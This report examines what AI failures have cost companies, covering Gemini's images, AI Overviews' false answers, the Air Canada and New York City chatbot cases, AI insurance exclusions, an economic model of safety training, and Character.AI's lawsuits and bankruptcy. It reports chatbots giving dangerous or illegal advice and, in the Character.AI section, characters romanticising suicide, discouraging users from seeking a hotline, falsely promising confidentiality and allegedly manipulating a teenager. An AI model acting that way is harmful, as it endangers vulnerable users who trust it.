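Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google had taken days to switch it off but needed about six months to repair it, and began to restore images of people in late August 2024, at first for paying customers. Google could leave the feature off that long because the rest of Gemini still worked without it.

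Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% to $138.75 on Monday, 26 February, their second-steepest daily loss in a year (Greek Reporter, 2024). FOX Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the total fall since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 0.6% over the same days. Subtracting that leaves a fall of 4.8%, or about $86 billion, that the general market does not explain. This is only a rough estimate of what the controversy cost, since it also reflects anything else investors learned about Alphabet that week.

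### AI Overviews

Raghavan's post had recommended Google Search to anyone who needed reliable information, because Search used "separate systems" from Gemini. Less than three months later, in May 2024, Google put AI-written answers called AI Overviews at the top of its search results for everyone in the United States.

Users soon began sharing bad AI Overviews. One suggested mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. According to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, others recommended putting gasoline in spaghetti and stated that only 17 American presidents had been white. Platformer confirmed that the feature was telling people to eat one to three rocks a day. In February, Fortune (2024) had described how investors were pressing companies like Google to release AI products quickly, and Google had now added one to search, its most important product.

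Within about two weeks of the launch, Google published an explanation titled *AI Overviews*, which said that the feature worked differently from a chatbot. The system first searches the web, and a language model then writes an answer from the pages it finds. This makes the model less likely to invent something, but leaves it dependent on what those pages say. Almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, a gap Google called a "data void". The satirical newspaper The Onion had written about it as a joke, and a company that makes geological software had republished the article. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum. Google also admitted that in a few cases the model had misread the page.

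Google said that it had tested AI Overviews extensively, including with people who tried to make it fail, but that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Microsoft's Kevin Scott had made the same argument about Sydney. The argument is more convincing for the answer about eating rocks than for the one about pizza. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the answer went viral, so a sample of typical searches would not have included the question, but cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary problem. Even if no tester could guess the exact question, jokes on forums and in The Onion were an obvious hazard for a system that repeats text from the web.

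Google made more than a dozen changes. It reduced the system's use of satire and forum posts, improved its ability to recognise nonsensical questions, and restricted when an Overview could appear, with extra limits for health. The fixes were quick but incomplete, and Fortune (2024) reported on 12 June that the glue advice was still appearing.

Google also said that many of the screenshots were fakes, including ones about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It reported finding content that broke its policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That rate covers harmful or obscene content, which is much rarer than wrong answers, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. Google gave no figure for accuracy, saying only that AI Overviews did about as well as "featured snippets", the short extracts it had long shown above some results.

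### What were investors punishing?

The $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value over Bard seems to reflect investors' doubts about Google more than doubts about chatbots in general. Microsoft had just announced a very similar product, and its shares rose by about 3% that day. They should have fallen as well if the telescope error had made investors distrust all chatbots. Alphabet's loss is therefore weaker evidence that the market punishes unreliable AI than people often take it to be.

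Alphabet had also held an event in Paris on 8 February that disappointed investors, partly because it revealed little about Bard. Coulter and Bensinger wrote that both the event and the error fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The Conversation reported that many people were asking whether this was Google's "Kodak moment", after the camera company that digital photography ruined. One day's share price can't show how much of the fall was due to the error and how much to the event. Still, a mistake about astronomy in an advertisement is far too small to explain a $100 billion loss in market value unless investors took it as a sign of a larger problem.

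Accuracy is part of the competition between search companies. If Google's answers are worse than Microsoft's, people may switch, and investors who sell Google's shares for that reason are partly punishing a faulty product. But the penalty then depends on how Google compares with its rivals. A company can avoid it by being slightly more accurate than the competition, or by launching sooner, even if every product on the market gives dangerous advice.

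The fall in the share price over Gemini's images is better evidence of a penalty for the failure itself, because no disappointing launch happened on the same day and the market as a whole barely moved. But here too investors had reason to worry about competition, and withdrawing the image generator made Google look slow as well as careless. A week before the pause, OpenAI had shown Sora, which generates video from text, and Fortune wrote that Google's head start in AI had "seemingly evaporated".

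AI Overviews' errors were the most dangerous of the three failures. The telescope error could not have hurt anyone, and Gemini's images offended many people and falsified history but did not put anyone in physical danger. A person who followed the advice about gasoline or rocks could have ended up in hospital, and Google gave that advice through the world's most popular search engine. Alphabet's shares nevertheless did not fall comparably. They stood at $166.62 on 2 May 2024, before the launch, according to CBS News' *Alphabet, Inc*, and reached a record close of $206.14 in February 2025, according to Macrotrends' *Alphabet*.

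A likely reason is that AI Overviews, despite their absurd answers, showed investors that Google could put AI into its search engine at full scale, which they had doubted in 2023.

The losses over Bard and Gemini were also temporary. Alphabet's shares were back above their pre-Bard price by mid-May 2023, about three months after the error. They recovered faster after the Gemini images. The shares traded at roughly $145 before that fall, and YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOG)* gives a closing price of $159.19 on 12 April 2024, less than seven weeks after the worst day. The failures may still have cost shareholders money, since the shares might have risen further without them. Studies of many companies at once can estimate that effect better. But managers who watched the share price would have seen the losses reversed within months.

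Alphabet's shares had a larger fall in October 2026 that was unrelated to chatbot mistakes. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reported that they dropped more than 10% in after-hours trading when the company's quarterly results missed expectations. Fund manager David Wagner said that investors worried about AI eating into Google's main business needed to see Search "accelerating, not decelerating". He added that people had thought Alphabet was behind in AI "not long ago".

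### How accurate AI Overviews are in 2026

AI Overviews have become more accurate since their launch, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct when AI Overviews ran on the model Gemini 2, and 91% with Gemini 3. Oumi ran the two rounds in October 2025 and February 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

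Google replied that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA contains some errors and favours questions that at least one AI model has got wrong, so its questions are harder than ordinary searches. Oumi also checked the answers with an AI model, which The Decoder points out can make mistakes. These objections weaken the 91% figure as an estimate of everyday accuracy. They matter less for the improvement between the rounds, since both rounds used the same kind of test.

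The same study also found that correct answers had become harder to confirm from the pages that the Overview linked to. The share that could not be confirmed rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Users therefore get less help in telling whether a particular answer is wrong.

Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, applied the 9% error rate to Google's more than five trillion searches a year and estimated that about 225 billion summaries a year are false or misleading. Nine per cent of five trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that about half of all searches produce an Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. At that rate, there would be about 62 billion false or misleading summaries a year, or 170 million a day.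 Trending searches aren't typical (half of these were about sport), so the true number could be well above or below this.

Xu and colleagues also tested Google's 2024 claim that AI Overviews show only information backed up by top web results. They split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had a language model compare each with the pages cited for it. Human checkers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

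| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Cited pages support the claim, at least loosely | 89.0% |
| Cited pages do not mention it | 7.0% |
| Cited pages contradict it | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The 7.0% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers could not read cited posts on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which AI Overviews cite often. But a claim can match its source and still be false. The glue advice would have passed this test, because someone on a forum had recommended glue.

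Choosing better sources was a large part of Google's repair in 2024, but it won't by itself stop Overviews from misstating those sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were on average more credible than other first-page results, but that Overviews with better sources were not much more faithful to them.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). By October two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). Liability could give Google a more direct reason to reduce errors than its share price did, because someone harmed by a false answer can sue even if the answer never goes viral.

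### What the growth says about lasting damage

Google's AI products have grown greatly since these failures. AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 (Cai, 2026), and the Gemini app passed one billion in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026). Pichai (2026) told investors that revenue from Search, the business that Bard and AI Overviews were supposed to endanger, grew 17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

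The number of people who use AI Overviews is poor evidence of trust, because Google places them above the other results and people see them without choosing to. Xu and colleagues note that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the text. They also cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users any more satisfied. AI Mode, Google's more conversational version of search, has more than a billion monthly users, but Montti (2026) reports in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* that a study tracking over 1,000 people found that they disliked it.

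The Gemini app is a better test, since people can easily use ChatGPT instead. Two years after the scandal over its images, Gemini was taking users from ChatGPT, the market leader. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its sample sizes, but a shift that large is unlikely to be noise.

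## Air Canada's chatbot and the businesses that use other companies' models

Google built both the models and the products that embarrassed it, whereas deployers are businesses that buy the technology from another company. When a deployer's chatbot gives a wrong answer, the customer complains to the deployer, because its name is on the website. The best-known legal case about who pays for such errors began with a dispute over a few hundred dollars between Air Canada and a bereaved passenger.

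### A refund that did not exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the airline's chatbot, which told Moffatt that customers who needed to travel immediately or "have already travelled" could claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after the trip.

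Moffatt bought tickets there and back at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. (All amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars.)

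Moffatt then went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Neither side used a lawyer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read the documents, held no hearing, and ruled on 14 February 2024.

Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes someone a loss. A claimant has to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

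1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no way of knowing which part of the website was right.
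5. Moffatt lost money as a result, and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the separate-entity theory to the airline, but it comes from Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract but did not give the tribunal a copy.

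The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both of which lowered the damages, so by its own figures they should have been $670.88.

The chatbot's false answer probably wasn't an AI hallucination, though writers still use the case as an example of one, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* did in July 2026. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. The false answer was therefore more likely prewritten text, which the airline could have read and corrected. A business that uses a large language model can't read every answer in advance, so the same duty of reasonable care would probably require it to test and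 monitor the model.

### What the ruling is worth as a precedent

Gardiner Roberts' *Can statements by client facing AI Chatbots bind their owners* points out that other tribunals and judges don't have to follow the decision. The law academic Steve Hedley thought it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. But he also told colleagues in an email five days after the ruling that he expected many similar cases (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

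The ruling has influence because lawyers find its reasoning sensible. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write that South African courts may well reason the same way, but say they know of no reported case there about an AI chatbot.

The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result under German law when it ruled against Google in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument, much as Rivers had refused to make customers double-check a website, and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

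A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, when it dismissed a claim against a chatbot's developer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang had asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang produced evidence of the error, the chatbot offered compensation and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court held that an AI has no legal standing to make a promise, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak on its behalf.

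Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the Chinese approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". Developers in China are liable for false answers only if they were at fault. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

Rivers and the Hangzhou court agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person. This helped the customer in Canada, because it meant the chatbot's words were the airline's, but it helped the company in China, because it meant the chatbot's promise was nobody's. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own refund rules to someone about to pay the airline, and no one was better placed to get those rules right, whereas the Chinese chatbot was describing someone else's university. A shop or bank whose chatbot explains its own terms is much closer to Air Canada's position.

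None of these cases settles whether a developer must compensate its customers' customers. If a language model had misled Moffatt, the airline could have tried to bring the model's developer into the case. The developer would probably have replied that the airline had trained the chatbot badly. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer interviewed by National Magazine, compared this to an employer and a staffing agency blaming each other for a bad temp. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that Ontario's courts had not yet decided the question. They may not get the chance to decide it for claims of a few hundred dollars, because a deployer would spend far more on lawyers than it could recover.

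### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to explain the city's rules to business owners. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and businesses could refuse cash. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in the city.

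Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, knew about the Air Canada case. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), Kim said at a panel discussion, "That can't happen to government," and added that the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. On the same panel, Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot, praised Kim's office for working through concerns "but not as a means to slow things down".

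*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the chatbot online even after the reporters published their findings. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials improved some answers, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, and told users not to take its answers as legal or professional advice. Two years later, an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

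Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, had removed the chatbot by 4 February 2026 while looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the reporters' stories and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut.

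Bad publicity contributed to the removal, but it took almost two years, an election and a budget crisis. The city had little to lose in the meantime. Unlike Air Canada's passengers, business owners couldn't switch to a competitor, and an owner who followed the illegal advice would have been the one breaking the law. The disclaimers moved more of the risk onto users.

### Whom the public blames

YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives wrong information. The company using the chatbot was chosen by 54%, and its developer by 26%. Another 3% blamed the customer, and 3% blamed nobody.

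When asked a more general question, 71% said companies should be responsible for false information from their chatbots. The figure was 81% in Great Britain, 76% in Canada and 74% in the United States, but 64% in Germany and 57% in France. Slightly more people held companies responsible for errors on their websites (79%) or by their customer service staff (76%). Rivers did not distinguish between a chatbot and an ordinary web page in assigning responsibility.

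The answers show whom people think they would blame, but not whether they would stop buying. Most customers also don't know which model a company's chatbot runs on, so they could hardly blame its developer. Customers, one of the five channels in the earlier formula, therefore put pressure mainly on deployers. That pressure reaches developers only when a deployer demands a better model or changes supplier.

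### Insurers write AI out, and some write it in

A deployer that has to compensate someone may be able to recover the money from its insurer. For years, ordinary business policies paid for losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had the same experience with hacking twenty years ago, and responded by excluding it from standard policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

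In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone, damages property, or commits certain wrongs such as defamation, which insurers call "personal and advertising injury". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each form removes:

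| Form | Cover it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the company's products or completed work |

None of these would have affected Air Canada, because an overpriced ticket is neither an injury nor damage to property. A loss like Moffatt's falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for such policies, which removes cover for any use or development of AI and for failing to notice that a third party's content was AI-generated.

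Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which can let thousands of defective items through before anyone notices. Chatbots carry a similar risk when many businesses use the same model. One fault could affect all of them in the same week, so the risks to an insurer covering fifty of them would not be independent.

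It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. In April 2026, "a few carriers" were starting to use them, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many were doing so. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may not adopt the exclusions because customers would find such policies less attractive, and may instead charge extra to cover the risk.

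An insurance exclusion for AI can make a deployer more careful, because a company without cover bears the whole loss itself. But if its managers don't know they have lost the cover, the company bears that loss with no added reason to prevent it. In an interview reported by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally said that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's new company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits from alarm about these gaps.

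The first policies that expressly cover AI failures have also begun to appear. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving in this direction while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Insurers have few past losses to go on, so they need other evidence of how often a chatbot fails, and they can make cover depend on testing. To use invented numbers, if an untested chatbot has a 4% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, the insurer must charge at least $80,000 a year to break even. If testing halves that chance, the break-even premium falls to $40,000, and the deployer has a reason to spend up to the difference on tests. The saving recurs at every renewal, whether or not there has been a scandal.

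### Why deployers may train too much and the developer too little

Tsoy's assumption that only deployers pay for accidents roughly fits Air Canada and similar companies. In the model, which uses competing travel agencies as its example, the developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency then chooses how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally how many bookings to sell.

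An agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the unavoidable cost, and b and β govern the avoidable part, as in the simpler version earlier. The developer trains on n examples and the agency adds k of its own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they fit a particular agency's customers less well.

With the invented values b = $4, β = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, a million of the developer's examples count for as much as 10,000 of the agency's own.

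| Agency's own examples | Effective total | Avoidable cost per booking | Avoidable cost over a million bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4 cents | $40,000 |
| 30,000 | 40,000 | 2 cents | $20,000 |
| 150,000 | 160,000 | 1 cent | $10,000 |

If the agency pays 25 cents for each example, the first 30,000 cost $7,500 and save $20,000. The next 120,000 would cost $30,000 and save only $10,000. An agency without competitors would do best to stop at 30,000.

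When agencies compete, one that lowers its costs can also win customers from its rivals. Suppose 14 identical agencies offer fairly close substitutes (0.7 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, when one agency cuts its costs by a cent per booking, its profit rises by about 1.44 cents per booking. Its rivals together lose about 1.26 cents, so the industry gains only about 0.18 cents.

Each agency cares about its own 1.44 cents, so it trains until its effective total is about 51,000 examples, although about 13,000 would maximise the industry's combined profit. This is too much only if the goal is to maximise that profit, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices and any harm that accidents do to them.

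The developer has the opposite problem. Suppose it could train on eight million examples instead of one million. The eight million would be worth 40,000 of each agency's own examples, so each agency could buy 30,000 fewer and save $7,500. Together, the 14 agencies would save $105,000. If the extra seven million examples cost the developer 1.2 cents each, or $84,000 in total, the industry as a whole would save $21,000.

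But the developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates the fees. If the bargaining splits the gain evenly, the developer collects $52,500 and loses money on the extra training, so it doesn't do the extra training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

In this example, the agencies make up the shortfall with their own training, so the industry wastes money but its chatbots are no less safe. A small business that uses a model as supplied can't do this, so its customers are exposed to any safety problems the developer didn't fix.

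The model also applies to the question that Canadian lawyers raised, whether developers should be liable to a deployer's customers. In the model, moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes nobody's safety training or profit, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding liability for harm that no one pays for today can increase training if training prevents most of that harm. Otherwise, the extra cost mostly reduces profits and weakens the reason to invest. On this reasoning, a ruling against a developer would make chatbots safer only if it increased the total that the industry pays for accidents.

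These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. Tsoy assumes that the agencies are all alike, that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and that AI does not let one agency drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that the developer's reputation never suffers and that one agency's accident does not damage the reputation of the whole industry. The model also fits some of the cases here poorly. New York City had no competitors pushing it, and Air Canada probably needed to correct one paragraph rather than gather more training data.

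Tsoy could not easily have included catastrophic risks in the formula, because it represents accidents as frequent, fairly small losses that decline smoothly as training data grows. A catastrophe might happen once and cost more than the deployer and the developer together could pay, so neither would have a financial reason to prevent all of the harm. The assumption that only deployers pay also does not hold when a developer offers its chatbot directly to the public, because people who say it harmed them can sue the developer.

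## Character.AI: teenagers' deaths, lawsuits and bankruptcy, 2024–2026

Character.AI ran a chatbot app on language models it built itself. Several families sued it in 2024 and 2025, including one in Florida and one in Colorado that had each lost a child to suicide. The company settled with the families in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. In its court filings, the company attributes only part of its collapse to the lawsuits.

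### The product and its young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in 2021. Both had worked on LaMDA at Google and left after Google declined to release it. They opened Character.AI to the public in 2022.

A user creates a character by writing a name, a greeting and a description of its personality, and can then publish it for others to talk to. The description works much like a system prompt, and the model replies as the character. Sydney produced a hidden self only after Kevin Roose asked for one, but role-play was Character.AI's whole product. This makes it harder to say what counts as a malfunction, because a character described as a jealous girlfriend is following its description when it objects to the user going to bed.

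Character.AI said its platform was safe for anyone aged 13 or over, and the platform was very popular with children. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that reporters at the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Some claimed to be skilled in suicide prevention but drew the reporters into role-play that romanticised suicide. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

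Other characters posed as therapists. When two consumer groups tested one, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Bryan Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company trains its models on users' conversations, according to its documentation.

Those conversations helped make the company attractive to investors. According to Futurism, Character.AI and its backers promoted it as a "closed-loop" business, in which people's chats would improve the models, and better models would presumably attract more chats. Long conversations also helped the company earn money directly from users. Someone attached to a character is more likely to keep paying for a subscription, and after the company introduced advertising in mid-2025, longer conversations gave it more chances to show ads.

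Active users averaged about two hours a day on the app, according to a sworn declaration by chief executive Colin Adams, summarised in Rijo's (2026) *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The company pays for the computing behind each reply. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat therefore adds to costs and brings in no revenue unless it helps persuade the customer to renew. Advertising brings in revenue during that extra hour, so it gave the company a stronger reason to keep people talking.

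### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. Her complaint alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had by then rehired them.

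Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes people's right to receive what its chatbots write. Courts had rejected similar claims over songs, films and games on this ground. If the court had accepted this argument, most of the case could have ended before anyone examined the evidence. The company also argued that the app was not a "product" under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods.

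On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including claims against Google. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLM stands for large language model.)

Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations. This makes liability a more useful incentive, because a company can add an age check far more easily than it can predict every sentence its model will produce.

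Design and ideas are hard to separate in a language model, however. A developer decides how to fine-tune the model and what to filter, and these choices largely determine which ideas users read. A claim that a chatbot should have stopped a sexual conversation with a child could be about either design or ideas. Conway did not need to settle this because she was only deciding whether the case could continue. Other courts don't have to follow her decision.

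More families sued while the case was under way. In December 2024, two Texas families alleged that the chatbots had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content and that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old boy it could understand why some children kill their parents. In September 2025, families in Colorado and New York sued, and the Colorado parents alleged that the app had contributed to the suicide of their 13-year-old daughter.

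Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings did not include the terms. The Florida court did not close Garcia's case until October 2026, according to Bryan Jones.

No jury therefore decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death. That would have been hard to prove or disprove, because a suicide usually has several causes. Other developers knew that such a case could survive a motion to dismiss, but because of the secrecy they did not know how much this one had cost, so they had little to go on in estimating their own loss L from a similar failure.

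### What the company changed, and what came before

Character.AI announced most of its main safety measures soon after a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

| Announced | Pressure beforehand | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week | Stricter limits on sensitive content for minors, a notice after an hour of chat, and a clearer reminder that characters are not real people |
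| 12 December 2024 | The Texas families' lawsuit, three days earlier | A separate model for under-18s, stronger filters, and a promise of parental controls |
| March 2025 | An investigation by the Texas attorney general, opened in December | A weekly email telling parents how long a teenager spent on the app and with which characters |
| 29 October 2025 | New family lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, both in September | A two-hour daily limit for under-18s, new age checks, and an end to their open-ended chats by 25 November |

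The order of events doesn't prove that each lawsuit caused the change that followed it. Character.AI could hardly have built a separate model for teenagers in three days, so it must have started work before the Texas families sued. Garcia's complaint, filed seven weeks earlier, is a more plausible cause, or the company may already have planned the model and brought the announcement forward.

There is better evidence about why the company ended open-ended chats, because it gave its reasons. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes it as citing "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in the chats and how open-ended conversation itself might affect them. Earlier measures had filtered the content, but teenagers could still become attached to a character. By removing open-ended chat, the company accepted that the conversations themselves might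 be a problem for minors even when the model produced nothing offensive.

Under-18s could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 Character.AI announced further measures for all users, including more help for those who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

### What it cost to lose the teenagers

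Fewer people seem to have used Character.AI after the change, but its revenue did not fall. SiliconANGLE reported 20 million users in October 2025, about 10% of them under 18. Adams's declaration a year later gave about 12 million monthly users. Even if all the users the company knew were minors had left, they would account for about 2 million people, at most a quarter of the drop.

Some of the other six million may have been teenagers who registered as adults and then failed an age check. Adults may also have left because of the advertisements or because the company switched to cheaper models. Or the two figures may count different things. Rijo points out that the declaration doesn't give a date for the 12 million, so the size of the drop is also uncertain.

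The revenue figures have clearer dates. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. The combined $5.3 million that August was the company's highest monthly total ever, nine months after it had barred minors from open-ended chat. It might have earned more with them, but it could evidently afford the restriction. The company could have estimated the cost before Garcia sued, since it knew how much its declared minors were paying.

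### The states sue as well

The January settlements could not stop state governments from bringing their own cases. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in state court on 8 January 2026 (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). In its complaint, the state calls the end of open-ended chats a "purported restriction" because it applied only to people who reported that they were under 18. The state also alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

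Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company in May over characters that posed as doctors. Other states were also worried about these characters, and in October they made removing them a condition for any sale.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if nobody bid to keep it running.

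The court filings allow a rough separation of these causes. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from Adams's declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. Dividing the eight-month totals for computing and salaries by eight gives a monthly comparison:

| Item | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Computing, average for January–August 2026 | 7.0 |
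| Salaries and benefits, average for January–August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Computing alone cost more than the company earned in its best month. With 12 million users, it spent about 58 cents per user each month on computing and took in about 44 cents. Computing and salaries together exceeded revenue by roughly $4.2 million a month. The other $4 million to $5 million of the monthly loss covered lawyers, marketing, offices and everything else, so legal bills probably caused less than half of the total loss.

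This calculation mixes averages with figures for a single month, and the loss may not include the settlements. But in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the filings: legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, though the business was unsustainable even without them.

The company had already cut its computing bill roughly in half, from $13.8 million a month in 2024. It moved to cheaper chips and, instead of building its own large models, fine-tuned ones that other developers had released for anyone to use. Subscriptions and advertising grew meanwhile, but the company still lost money every month.

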